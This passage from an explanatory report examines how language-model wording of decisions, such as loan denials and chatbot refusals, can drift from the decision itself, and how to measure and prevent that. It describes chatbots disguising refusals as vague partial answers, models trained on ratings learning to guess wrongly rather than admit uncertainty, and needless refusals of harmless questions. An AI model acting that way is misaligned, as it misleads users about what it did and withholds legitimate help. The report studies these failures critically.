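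The researchers assigned the reasons to questions as part of the study design, so "I found conflicting information" did not describe anything the model had done. Readers were still more satisfied when they got a reason, and which reason they saw made no difference. A chatbot could therefore raise its satisfaction ratings by giving any plausible reason, much as a wrong reason for a loan denial could satisfy an applicant who can't check it.

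### Wrong answers that people preferred to refusals

In every group that saw refusals, people were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with wrong ones and least satisfied with refusals. The averages were roughly 3.8, 3.0 and 1.4 in the published figures. People also rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

This doesn't mean that people knowingly chose false information. Nobody told them which answers were wrong, and they rated the wrong ones at about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.9 for the correct ones. Most readers probably saw a wrong answer as fairly good but somewhat doubtful. They also never had to choose between a wrong answer and a refusal to answer the same question, and believing what they read had no consequences for them.

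The result still matters for training, because developers use human ratings to teach models which replies to give. If raters give 3 points to a wrong answer and 1.4 to an honest "I'm unable to answer", a model trained on those ratings will learn to guess. A model trained to maximise satisfaction could similarly learn to replace open refusals with vague, partial compliance, even if fewer people then understood that it had refused.

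People rated answers from a chatbot that refused some questions as no more accurate than answers from a version that never refused. They did not seem to infer that a chatbot that sometimes refuses is more careful when it does answer. So a developer can't count on refusals to make people trust the chatbot's other answers.

### Should a refusal be gentle or explicit?

The main argument for gentle wording is that open refusals annoy people, often for no good reason. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to blow up a balloon has made a mistake, and general advice about balloons would be more useful than "I can't answer that." The traveller likewise learns from the vague visa reply which three things to check. People may also give up on a tool that keeps refusing. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, willingness to use the chatbot again averaged 4.28 out of 7 after partial compliance and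 2.51 after a direct refusal.

The finding about future use may be weaker than it looks, because most people seem able to dislike a refusal without thinking much worse of the chatbot. Zheng and colleagues asked about future use straight after each reply, when a refusal was fresh in people's minds. Nahar and colleagues asked people to judge the whole system after all 18 replies, and found no significant difference between the versions that refused and the one that didn't. Only people with a strong dislike of uncertainty preferred the version that never refused.

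A traveller who reads "I can't answer that" may be irritated, but she knows that the question is still open and that she has to ask the embassy. Suppose that 90 out of 100 travellers contact the embassy after a direct refusal, and only 60 do so after the vague reply. With the direct refusal as the plain baseline, the drift for that action is −30 percentage points. If one in five travellers needs a visa, about 6 of the 30 who no longer check will arrive at the airport without one. In this invented example, average satisfaction is a poor guide because the other 94 travellers got a more pleasant reply without being harmed, and their ratings would far outnumber those of the six who missed their flights.

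How much this matters depends on what the reader stands to lose. Mistaking a vague reply for a complete one does no harm to someone who asks about visas out of curiosity, but it could have serious consequences for a patient asking whether two medicines are safe together, or for anyone with a deadline.

A chatbot can also be gentle and explicit in the same reply:

> I can't tell you whether you need a visa. It depends on your nationality, how long you stop and whether you leave the airport. The embassy can tell you for certain.

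This reply contains all the information in the vague one, and the traveller also learns that she doesn't have her answer yet and where to get it. It resembles the feedback on cover letters in which a kind summary followed the harsh criticism without replacing it. Neither refusal experiment tested such a reply, so it is unclear how favourably people would still view partial compliance after reading the first sentence.

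A chatbot can be open about a refusal without giving the reason for it. An airline may not want to discuss its legal liability, and a detailed reason could sometimes help someone with bad intentions. The traveller can look elsewhere as long as she knows the chatbot won't answer.

### What OpenAI's guidelines imply

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values. Two of them apply directly to requests that a model meets only in part. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows and does, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.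 Both are reasons to tell the traveller that the chatbot won't answer her question. After a vague reply, she doesn't know what the chatbot did, and if she thinks she already has her answer, she won't know that she needs to ask someone else.

In the new version, OpenAI also objects to a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this replaces the person's judgment with the model's own (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). A concealed refusal raises a similar problem, because people can't object to a decision or work around it if they don't know about it.

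Another change could have the opposite effect. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules so that style would depend more on users' preferences, and users in the refusal experiment preferred the vague reply. But a chatbot can admit to refusing in whatever tone the user likes, so a preference about style need not decide whether it admits this.

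Models also don't always behave as their written guidelines describe. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the document. But the Model Spec also covers conflicting instructions, personality and style, among other topics, so a model could score well overall and still disguise many of its refusals.

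## Measuring whether the wording kept the decision

An overall score can hide disguised refusals, and it can hide misread denials in the same way. An organisation that wants to know whether its letters preserve its decisions should therefore test each kind of decision separately. It can use three checks:

| Check | What it compares | Link it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict recovery | The decision someone gets from the letter alone, and the recorded decision | Verdict to text |
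| Reasons and strength | The reasons and hedges in the letter, and those in the record | Verdict to text |
| Reader action | What people do after the letter, and after a plain baseline | Text to reader |

The first two are practical to run on thousands of letters. The third requires people, but it is the only one that measures rendering drift.

### Recovering the verdict

In a *verdict recovery* test, someone who can't see the record reads a letter and answers "approved", "denied" or "can't tell". Without the third option, people who found the letter unclear would have to guess, and half of them might guess right. The tester counts correct answers separately for approvals and denials. The test can catch a letter that contains the word "denied" but reads like good news, which a search for the word would miss.

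A language model can also read the letters, so an organisation could test every one it sends. If the model can't recover the verdict, the letter is probably unclear. But some people may still miss a verdict that the model recovers, because the model processes the whole text and a person may stop after a friendly opening.

### Extracting the reasons

Checking the reasons requires an extractor, a language model that lists the claims in a letter. For *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, the Antwerp researchers used Grok 4.20, which read each letter without seeing the correct answers. They chose it partly because language models tend to favour text from their own family, and Grok's maker had produced none of the models that wrote the letters. They checked 100 extractions by hand and found six errors: three wrong values, one wrong direction, one wrong choice of main inputs and one missed probability.

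One wrongly extracted direction per 100 letters hardly matters for GPT-4o mini, which has about 86 sign errors, but it matters more for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has about 4. The researchers therefore also checked the extractions behind every significant difference between social groups.

They calculated accuracy as

accuracy = correct / (n − missing)

where n is the number of inputs they scored and "missing" is the number for which the extractor found no claim. A letter that states one of three reasons correctly and omits the others scores 1 / (3 − 2), or 100 percent. The researchers reported separately how many of the main inputs each letter mentioned, and any test of decision letters should do the same.

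This comparison doesn't test whether the recorded reasons describe a statistical model correctly. Shanklin and colleagues argue that anyone testing that must justify how they interpret an explanation, which inputs they compare and how they combine the results.

### Asking a judge the right question

An LLM judge rates a text instead of listing its claims, and its ratings depend heavily on the question asked. Arunkumar had three judges each rate 2,800 explanations of denials from 1 to 5. The questions included whether the reasons were true and whether changing exactly the cited facts would get the request approved. Software had already determined which explanations had recourse validity, meaning that some change to the cited facts could reverse the denial.

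The last two columns give the chance that a judge rated an explanation with recourse validity above one without it, counting ties as half. A judge that guessed would score 0.50.

| Judge | Explanations rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | Asked about true reasons | Asked whether acting would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

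A judge can reasonably approve a true reason that doesn't help the applicant. But the judges' ratings of whether a reason was true also barely helped to identify which explanations gave a reason the rules had actually applied. When asked whether acting on an explanation would work, two judges identified most of the failures and the third did much worse. Arunkumar could tell which judges did well only because the rules supplied exact answers, so an organisation should test a judge on letters with known faults before relying on it.

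Asking one question can also change the answer to another. GPT-6 Luna's rating of overall quality scored 0.94 as a test of recourse validity when it came right after the question about acting, and 0.89 when Arunkumar asked for it separately.

### Comparing how certain two texts sound

There is no exact answer for how certain a text sounds, so the standard has to come from people, who often disagree. Belem and colleagues showed 129 people pairs of texts, drawn from a set of 240 pairs, and asked which text in each pair sounded more certain. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement.

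The researchers then compared their judge, GPT-5.4 mini, with the average human rating. The judge's rank correlation with that average was 0.47, while a typical person's rank correlation with the average of the others was 0.34, so the judge predicted the average view better than a randomly chosen person would. It can't predict how a particular patient or doctor will read a report, because people differ too much.

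Showing the judge both texts together, in both orders, worked better than scoring each text separately. In a test with findings that the researchers had reworded to sound more or less certain, older classifiers detected the weaker versions but mostly missed the stronger ones. One gave 0.989 to a claim that examples "demonstrate" an effect, so the score could barely rise when the wording became "definitively prove" (0.998). GPT-5.4 nano also tended to give both versions the same score when it rated them one at a time.

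On the pairs that people rated, the paired judge's correlation with their average view was 0.16 higher than the best older classifier's. Some of that gain may come from the newer model, since the researchers changed both the model and the method.

### Two auditors, two error rates

A second judge can show how much a result depends on the first judge. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite complaints about US financial companies in 36 styles, such as those of an older or a college-educated writer, while preserving every fact. AI systems then decided what remedy each complaint deserved. In that study, the wording came before the decision, but the same check on the rewrites would work for letters.

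Two auditors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compared 1,440 rewrites with the originals and flagged changes of fact that could affect the remedy. Priest also gave them texts with deliberately altered facts, and they flagged 99 and 98 percent of these. Of the ordinary rewrites, weighted to represent all the complaints, Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 3.3 percent and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7 percent. Only 1.8 percent were flagged by both.

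The auditors gave the same answer for 84.5 percent of the rewrites, which sounds reassuring. But both flagged so few that they would have agreed on about 81.5 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.845 − 0.815) / (1 − 0.815) = 0.16

The planted changes were probably too easy to detect. They included a documented bank error with a loss in dollars, but a renderer is more likely to make a subtler change, such as dropping a "perhaps". A better test would plant changes as subtle as the ones renderers make.

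Removing the flagged rewrites barely made the decisions more consistent. In the audited sample, GPT-4o mini's decisions about paying compensation differed between two versions of the same complaint in 5.0 percent of pairs before the removal and 4.7 percent after. A text can therefore pass a fact check and still lead its reader, here a language model, to a different decision.

### Drift for each verdict

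The third check applies the drift formula to each verdict v separately, with P again as the share of readers who take action a:

drift(a, v) = P(a | rendered text, v) − P(a | plain baseline, v)

In a hypothetical test, a lender selects 100 approvals and 100 denials and prepares two letters for each, one worded by the language model and one plain. Each of 400 recruits reads one letter, imagines being the applicant, and says whether they would sign the contract for a car that day. The correct answer is yes for an approval and no for a denial.

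| Letters | Sign after approval | Sign after denial | Right action overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 85 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 181 of 200 (90.5%) |
| Rendered | 98 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 178 of 200 (89.0%) |

Overall accuracy fell by only 1.5 points because the warmer letters reassured people who had the loan and misled people who didn't, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. But five times as many people with a denial would sign. The drift for signing is +13 percentage points for approvals, where it helps, and +16 for denials, where it could leave someone with a car they can't pay for.

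The average would be even more misleading if the lender approved 90 percent of its applicants. With that weighting, the share of right actions would rise from 86.1 percent with the plain letters to 96.2 percent with the rendered ones. The lender might then adopt the rendered letters, even though they make the most serious mistake five times as common.

With 100 readers in each group, some of the difference could be chance. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval is

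drift ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ )

where p and p₀ are the shares who sign after the rendered and plain letters, and n and n₀ are the numbers of readers. For denials, this is 16 ± 1.96 × √(0.0016 + 0.000384), or about 7 to 25 points. The lender can be fairly confident that its letters increase signing, but not by how much. The formula assumes that each letter has one reader and each reader has one letter. If ten people read the same letter, the calculation has to allow for the fact that its wording affects all ten.

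### How much does the baseline itself vary?

Suppose the lender shows the same plain denials to another 100 people, and 7 say they would sign instead of 4, a difference of 3 points with no change in wording. At such low rates, about 95 percent of repeats would differ by less than roughly 6 points, so a drift of 16 points is well outside this noise, but a drift of 4 is within it.

The measured drift also varies with the choice of baseline sentence. If 9 in 100 people would sign after reading "We are unable to approve your application", the rendered letters have a drift of only 11 points against that wording. The lender should therefore test two plain sentences and report both results.

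Priest's experiment shows why this matters. One of the systems, Jev, gave a probability for each of three remedies, and Priest measured how much of the total probability moved from one remedy to another between two readings:

| What differed | Average share of probability that moved |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same text scored again) | 0.021 |
| Order of the three options | 0.058 |
| Wording, in the same writer's style | 0.091 |
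| Wording and writer's style | 0.092 |

The third row shows that almost any rewording had about the same effect as the writer's style. Someone who had run only the last comparison might have attributed the whole shift to that style. Likewise, a lender that finds drift after making its letters friendlier can't attribute the drift to the friendlier tone until it has tested another neutral wording.

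### Language models as stand-in readers

Using language models in place of human readers is faster than recruiting people, but the results can be very different. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to judge whether a person or an AI had written a short text, using hints from a language model, such as "Look for em dashes." Over 21,263 judgments, the volunteers were right 51.3 percent of the time. When Qwen 3.6 took the reader's place with the same kind of hints, it was right 76.4 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that the model could already recognise AI text, so it could do well even with hints that didn't help people.

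They then trained a model to write hints that would lead readers to the right answer, and tested the results on new participants. These are the estimated percentages of right answers:

| Hints | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| From the untrained model | 51.2 |
| Trained on simulated readers' choices | 55.2 |
| Trained on people's choices | 63.8 |

Here too, the average doesn't show that results differed between human-written and AI-written texts. Ordinary hints helped people recognise human writing, but accuracy on AI-written texts stayed below 50 percent. With the hints trained on people's choices, accuracy on AI-written texts was 60.8 percent.

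A language model can help find letters worth testing, but its choices are weak evidence of what an applicant would do. The same doubt applies to the six models that Arunkumar used as readers of incomplete denials.

### Predicting decisions and spotting errors

One test of an explanation is whether it helps readers predict other decisions. Someone who has read that the car loan was denied only because of the applicant's debts would expect the lender to approve a similar applicant with debt payments of 38 percent and 7 months in the job. The lender would deny that applicant too, so the wrong prediction shows that the explanation left out a reason.

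Mayne and colleagues measure the benefit of an explanation as

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the accuracy of predictions from 80 to 85 percent, the gain is 25 percent of the possible improvement (0.05 / 0.20). Measured this way, the gains for 18 language models that explained their own decisions ranged from 11 to 37 percent. But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors gave the wrong answer. The predictors were language models, so people might gain more or less from the same explanations.

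Another test is whether an explanation helps readers notice a wrong answer. Accuracy is a poor measure of this. If 90 percent of a model's answers are right, a reader who accepts everything is right 90 percent of the time without catching any errors. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, therefore divide the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether readers judge it correctly without the explanation. They calculate how often readers are right with the explanation in each group, then average the four results. A reader who accepts everything scores 0 in the two groups of wrong answers and 1 in the two groups of right answers, for an average of 0.5.

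In one study, 19 students judged answers to competition maths problems. They were right 83.6 percent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 percent when they also saw the model's reasoning. Seeing the reasoning raised accuracy from 55.0 to 84.8 percent for language models that had to judge without thinking first. A test using only these models would have suggested that the explanations were very useful. When the reasoning was shown, the models and the students agreed moderately, with a kappa of about 0.5.

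An organisation could use the same idea to test the staff who approve its letters. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), each participant saw ten explanations, one correct and nine with different kinds of error, and had to find the faulty step. In letters, the errors could be a wrong figure, a reversed reason or a missing hedge. But someone who rejected every letter would score 90 percent if nine out of ten were faulty, so the test should include more correct letters or report false alarms separately.

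### Has anyone tested the whole chain?

No published study seems to start with a fixed decision, take an ordinary sample of texts written to convey it, and track what the people concerned then did. The experiment by Marusich and colleagues has the most suitable design, because it used the AI prediction alone as a baseline. But the prediction stayed visible beside the explanation, so the text could not hide or reverse it.

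Shu and colleagues measured the decisions people made after seeing real model output, but they deliberately left verdicts out of the hints. The shopping experiment by Alessa and colleagues covered both links, but it used only hypothetical purchases and summaries that had wrongly become positive.

In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), a language model wrote the explanations during the experiment, so the researchers had to check the texts afterwards. They excluded six people whose explanations contained stray text such as "Here is a new explanation". That makes sense in a study of particular kinds of explanation, but a study of drift should keep such people, because real applicants would receive the faulty letters too.

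A lender could run the full test by randomly sending denied applicants either a letter worded by the model or a plain one, both with the reasons the law requires. It could count how many phone or apply again within a month, and survey them on whether they tried another lender. It would need about 1,500 applicants per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 55 percent in the share who try another lender.

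Even then, a few very bad letters could go unnoticed. If 2 percent of denials had a drift of 40 points and the rest had none, the average would be 0.8 points. The lender could find many of these letters with verdict recovery, test them on more readers, and weight the result by their share of all letters.

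## Keeping the wording to the decision

A lender that finds that its letters drift from its decisions can change the instructions it gives the language model, the information it supplies, the model it uses, or how it handles the text before sending it. The woman with the car loan needs a letter that gives both reasons for her denial, with their figures, and doesn't hint at a review that the lender doesn't offer. Most of these remedies improve how the letter states the reasons, but few would remove the hint.

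### Adding instructions

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Belem and colleagues tested three such instructions on rewrites of research findings, adding them one at a time: keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and keep the same degree of certainty. With all three, the share of rewrites whose certainty changed fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent for paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent for news-style versions.

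Most of the improvement in paraphrases came from fewer of them sounding more certain than the original. That share fell from 26.7 to 19.4 percent, while the share that sounded less certain fell only from 23.9 to 20.7 percent. The two errors were then about equally common and could offset each other in an average. A lender that looked only at the average change in certainty might therefore think it had solved the problem while individual applicants were still getting letters that sounded too certain or not certain enough.

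Instructions can do much more about missing reasons. Arunkumar compared several prompts on three small models, using denials with more than one reason. The table gives the percentage of explanations with recourse validity, ordered from lowest average to highest. The last column gives the average share of cited facts that belonged to a reason for the denial.

| Prompt | Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Relevant facts |
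|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say what the person would need to change | 34 | 25 | 29 | 86 |
| Standard request | 40 | 23 | 31 | 84 |
| Name every rule behind the denial | 79 | 84 | 55 | 77 |
| Include the smallest sufficient change, which software supplies | 90 | 79 | 58 | 94 |
| Name every rule, at any length | 88 | 84 | 67 | 71 |
| Explain every reason, which software supplies | 98 | 100 | 87 | 90 |

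Asking the models what the person should change made no real difference. Asking for every rule raised the scores of all 14 open models that had started below 90 percent, by 14 to 61 percentage points. The commercial models gained at most 5 points because they had little room to improve.

The last column shows a drawback of the instruction. When the small models had to name every rule, they cited more facts, and more of those facts had nothing to do with the denial. In the car-loan letter, the same instruction would probably restore the missing job requirement, but it might also add her income, which was high enough. The instruction also works less well in complicated cases. On denials with four or more reasons, it raised the small open models' average only from 12 to 43 percent.

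### Changing what the model receives

The best result in the table came when software worked out every reason from the rules and listed them in the prompt, so the model only had to put them into words. With that help, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B did as well as the best commercial models had done when they had to find the reasons themselves. The lender in the car-loan case already has such a list, since its rules produced the denial, so it could use this remedy with almost no extra work.

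The list should include the limits as well as the facts. When the prompt gave the smallest sufficient change, it included the facts to change and their current values, but not the values they had to reach. Only 30 to 69 percent of the resulting texts contained advice that worked as written. That is much better than the 17 to 21 percent when the prompt only asked what to change, but many people would still get useless advice. "Reduce your debt payments" is less useful to the woman with the car loan than "reduce them to 40 percent of your income or less".

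An organisation can also withhold information that the model doesn't need. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* tested this by removing sex, race, age and health from the prompts. The models then almost stopped mentioning these attributes, and GPT-4.1's tone no longer differed significantly between boys and girls. But the wrong reasons remained, because facts such as years of experience had triggered them. GPT-4o mini also invented more answers without the attributes, and the share of facts it reported correctly for women in the Saudi data fell from 95.6 to 84.2 percent.

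The researchers found significant differences between groups unless they both withheld these attributes and used one of the two most accurate models. Even then, they could have missed small differences, because each dataset had 100 people. The car lender has no reason to give the renderer the applicant's sex or race, since none of its four tests uses them. But leaving them out would not correct any of the four altered letters.

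Using a stronger model is the simplest way to get the reasons right, as the sign errors in the Antwerp study showed. It is less reliable for keeping the right degree of certainty, since GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of news-style findings about as often as its smallest version did. An accurate model can also still add things. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the fewest sign errors, but it wrote the disclaimers about race and the doubtful advice to ask for an 18-month loan.

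### Templates, slots and closed lists

The lender can also take some of the writing away from the model. In a *template*, a person writes the sentences in advance and leaves slots for code to fill from the record. The woman's letter could then read:

> We have denied your application for a loan of 12,000 dollars. Your debt payments would take 46 percent of your income, which is above our limit of 40 percent. You have been in your present job for 7 months, and our minimum is 12 months.

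Code fills in the figures and includes the sentences about debt only if the applicant failed the debt test. Four tests can produce 15 combinations of failures, but the lender needs to write only four template explanations, one for each test. The language model can't change a figure or drop a reason, because it writes neither. A mistake in a template would reach everyone who failed that test, but the lender would have to find and correct it only once.

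A *closed list* gives the model more freedom by letting it choose among approved phrases. The list prevents invented wording, but the model can still choose badly. The models that described simulated floods chose from fixed lists, and many still picked the wrong phrase. Where an organisation has a published scale, code can choose the phrase instead, and would label a 72 percent chance "likely" every time.

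Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions*, describe a working system that divides the work in a similar way to price group orders for a tourism company. A language model reads the orders, which are mostly screenshots of chat messages, and chooses which pricing rule applies. It can refer only to services in a fixed catalogue, and code calculates every price. In six months the company processed 3,960 orders this way and reduced its order team from 15–20 people to 3. This shows the division is practical, but the researchers don't report how often the prices were wrong, and people still had to correct the list of items in nearly half of the orders.

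### Are templates too hard to read?

The usual objection to templates is that people find them stiff and hard to follow, and prefer a narrative. There is some evidence for this. General readers in David Martens's earlier work found narratives more convincing than SHAP scores alone. Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, measured readability with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the years of schooling a text requires:

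grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The raw output of the explanation software had an average reading grade level of 21.8, which is postgraduate level. The best language model lowered this to 12.9.

Both comparisons are with technical output that no lender would send to an applicant, so they don't show that narratives are easier than well-written templates. The plain baseline for the car loan is a single 42-word sentence with a grade of about 18. The template above gives the same information in five sentences, with a grade of about 5. Nearly all of the improvement comes from adding full stops. The formula can't measure whether an applicant knows which payments count as debt, and neither study tested that.

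A template's main weakness is that it can't answer a question its author didn't expect. The woman may want to know whether her credit card counts as debt, and a language model could explain that better than a fixed sentence. This is a reason to let a model write some of the text, but not the verdict or the reasons for it.

### Checking the text before sending it

If a model does write freely, software can compare its text with the record and replace it when something is wrong. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, tested this on simulated industrial sensors. When a reading is unusual, a set of detectors decides whether the process has changed, the instrument is faulty or the data got corrupted on the way. They can also leave the cause undetermined. A language model then explains the decision to an operator, who sees the explanation only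 if it follows six rules:

1. It has the required format.
2. It names the cause that the detectors chose.
3. Every number in it occurs in the record.
4. It recommends a next step from the approved list for that cause.
5. No sentence asserts a different cause.
6. It has at most 80 words.

If the text breaks a rule, or the model doesn't respond, the operator gets a template instead. The third rule allows for rounding. A number x with d decimal places passes if the record contains a number a such that

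|x − a| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d)

If the lender's record gave the woman's debt share as 46.3 percent, "46 percent" would pass and "47 percent" would not.

Four models wrote 1,300 explanations, and 1,296 passed the rule check. The other four lacked a closing brace. Klymenko then read 50 of the accepted texts and judged 46 of them faithful to the evidence. The four unfaithful texts were all by Qwen2.5 7B, which had written 20 of the 50. So even when nearly all texts follow the rules, about one in five of a particular model's texts may be unfaithful, though 20 texts are too few for a precise estimate.

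The unfaithful texts passed because the rules cover the form of a text more than its meaning. Two other accepted texts gave 40 seconds as the time a sensor value had been stuck, but that was the time between the first alarm and the decision. The number was in the record, so the rule allowed it. The same rule would accept a letter telling the woman that her debt payments would take 40 percent of her income and that the limit is 46.

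An explanation could also pass the rules without being informative. The two smallest models quoted a measurement in only about 15 percent of their texts and often just repeated the definition of the cause. The template always includes evidence from the detectors, so an operator would often have learned more if the model's text had failed and the template had replaced it.

Pratama and Tseng propose similar checks for credit letters. Every factor in the letter must be among those in the prompt, its direction must match its score, and the letter must mention the most important factor. Their faulty letter would have failed all three. But a lender with several independent rules needs a stricter version of the last check, since naming only the most important reason could leave an applicant without recourse. Here is how five possible checks would handle the altered car-loan letters:

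| Check | Softened tone | Added caveat | Wrong reason | Missing reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every figure is in the record | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Every reason is a test she failed | passes | passes | blocked | passes |
| Every failed test appears | passes | passes | blocked | blocked |
| Every failed test appears with her figure and the limit | blocked | passes | blocked | blocked |
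| Every sentence is on an approved list | blocked | blocked | passes | passes |

The approved list lets the wrong reason through because the lender needs a sentence about late payments for other applicants. No single check blocks all four letters, but the approved list combined with either of the two checks above it does. A lender that uses such a pair has more or less gone back to using a template.

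### Using a second model as a checker

A second language model can look for errors of meaning that fixed rules miss. Mermigkis and colleagues had one model explain the output of explanation software and another accept or reject each text. People then judged the same texts and found errors in 209 of the 940 explanations by GPT-OSS 20B. Qwen3 30B, the checking model, had rejected 182 of these, along with 18 good texts. Of the texts it accepted, 3.6 percent were faulty, compared with 22.2 percent before the check.

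The choice of checker matters a lot. DeepSeek-R1 14B caught only 9 of the same 209 errors, which is almost the same as having no check. Planted errors were again easier to catch than natural ones. Qwen3 30B made no mistakes on a set of deliberately altered texts, but it caught only 87 percent of the errors that arose naturally.

A rejected text went back to the first model with the checker's comments. In a test with 65 faulty explanations, most pairs of models produced accepted versions of 63 of them within ten rounds. But the checker can accept a faulty text, and each rewrite of a difficult letter gives it another chance to do so. If half of all drafts of a complicated letter were faulty, and Qwen3 30B judged them as well as it did in the study, about 12 percent of the accepted versions would be faulty.

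The process took five to seven model calls and about three minutes per explanation. A lender that sends 100,000 denials a year would need about 5,000 hours of computing, which one machine could complete within the year. Three minutes is fast enough for a letter but would be too slow for a live chat.

In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, Yifan He and David Martens (2026) used critics to correct the values, directions and order of reasons in a narrative, and one version of their system reached 100 percent faithfulness. When they added another critic to improve the writing, the text generally read better but faithfulness fell. An organisation that has a model polish its letters should therefore check them after the polishing.

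### What if the decision is wrong?

All these remedies make the text match the recorded decision, even if that decision is wrong. In Klymenko's test, the detectors chose the wrong cause in 26 of 260 cases, and every accepted explanation in those cases repeated it. Letting the model express doubt when it disagrees may seem better.

Klymenko's results suggest otherwise. When the models saw the evidence without the detectors' decision, the best of them, Qwen2.5 7B, found the right cause in 9 of the 26 cases. But it also disagreed with the detectors in 89 of the 234 cases they had got right. If it had hedged whenever it disagreed, most of its hedges would have cast doubt on correct decisions. A newer model might do better, but a lender could then use it to flag cases for a person to review before sending the letter, since the applicant can do little with a vague doubt in the text.

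### How later text can undo a fixed verdict

A common compromise is to fix the sentence that states the verdict and let the writer word the rest freely. Panossian (2026) did this in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, which tested whether the format of a psychological theory affects the similarity of the programs two language models write from it. Before running the study, Panossian published a sealed plan that tied each possible outcome to a permitted sentence. If the study ran properly but failed any of its criteria, the conclusion had to be that the hypothesis "was not supported under the frozen SPECFORM conditions", followed by a list of the failures.

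The study failed 89 of its 108 tests. The abstract reports the negative verdict, but it also contains the sentence "One endpoint moved" and explains that one measure improved significantly, though by too little in one of the two analyses. This is accurate and useful to other researchers, but someone who skims the abstract might mainly remember the one positive result. The plan determined the conclusion but not how much attention the rest of the text would draw to the exception.

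In a decision letter, the effect could be more serious. Suppose the lender fixes all five sentences of the template and lets the model add a closing paragraph, which it uses for the caveat about an automated assessment. The verdict is still there and nothing contradicts it, but the applicant can't tell from the fixed sentences whether it is final, and her next step depends largely on that. Readers normally assume a writer has a reason for including a sentence. The most obvious reason to mention a possible mistake is that somebody could correct it, so she rings the lender.

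A rule against contradictions can't catch this, because the template leaves the question of a review open. The lender can close it by fixing two more sentences:

> This decision is final. You may apply again at any time, but you would need to meet both limits.

Now she knows that there will be no review and that paying off her credit card won't be enough. If the model adds a caveat that suggests a review, a checker can also compare it with the fixed sentence it contradicts. The general approach is to identify what readers need to know to act, such as whether they can appeal, by when, and what would change the outcome, and to state that in fixed text too.

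Nobody seems to have tested with readers how often a later paragraph undoes a fixed verdict, or whether these extra sentences prevent that. The closest evidence is the experiment with cover letters, in which a kind summary after harsh criticism made people feel better about the criticism without clearly changing how much they revised. So a lender probably doesn't have to remove all warmth from its letters. It can write "We are sorry to send you this news" without giving the woman a reason to put off asking another lender, as "you are very close" does.
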